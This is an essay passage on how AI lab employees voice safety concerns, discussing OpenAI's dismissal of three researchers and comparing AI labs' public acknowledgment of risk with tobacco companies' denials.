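On October 1, OpenAI said it had fired three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. A spokesperson told CBS News that they had handled it "outside established company procedures" and broken the trust essential to the company's work (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). CNA's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' information* (2026) reports that the violations included work involving an outside organization that evaluates AI models. All three had regularly posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).

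OpenAI may have had good grounds. A lab has secrets that a rival or a foreign government could misuse, and a worried employee has no special right to share them. But other staff could conclude that it is safe to worry in public and unsafe to give evidence to an outsider. They would then voice worries more often and share evidence less often, even though sharing evidence is the more useful form of dissent.

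It would help to know how OpenAI has treated employees who mishandled similar information for reasons unrelated to safety. If it fired them too, the dismissals look like ordinary enforcement. If it only warned them, the three researchers' opinions probably influenced the decision to fire them.

### How the labs differ from tobacco companies

The leaders of AI labs publicly acknowledge the danger. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. An OpenAI employee who says the same is therefore agreeing with the company's leadership. Cigarette companies kept disputing the danger of smoking while the law made them print warnings on their packs. AI companies' leaders have issued warnings themselves,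 while President Trump has called the push for a slowdown a "HOAX."

Executives may still sound more worried in private than in public. Coxon wrote that many choose sensible-sounding words for the press and then express fear to colleagues. If so, they publicly understate their worry, as tobacco executives did, but their public statements are already alarming.

Critics and lab staff also often belong to the same circles. Benton went from a lab to an organization that checks labs, and he still quotes his old manager with respect. It is hard for staff to dismiss a critic as ignorant when he was a colleague until August. Lab employees also supply critics with some of their best material. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post. Few workers in other stigmatized industries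 have done so much to spread the case against their own industry. But a shared circle can also reward staff for sounding worried, because they want the respect of critics they see socially.

The most important difference is probably that the gravest harm from AI is still a prediction, so AI lab workers can say their work might cause human extinction without admitting that it has hurt anyone. Tobacco companies' lawyers knew that an admission of harm could help smokers' families in court, but no one can sue an AI lab over an extinction that is only predicted.

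Lab employees who speak candidly about extinction may not be as candid about people AI has already harmed, such as a worker who lost her job to it or a user misled by a chatbot. Researchers could interview the same employees about both. If employees who are frank about extinction become defensive about these harms, the labs are more like the older industries than their warnings make them seem.
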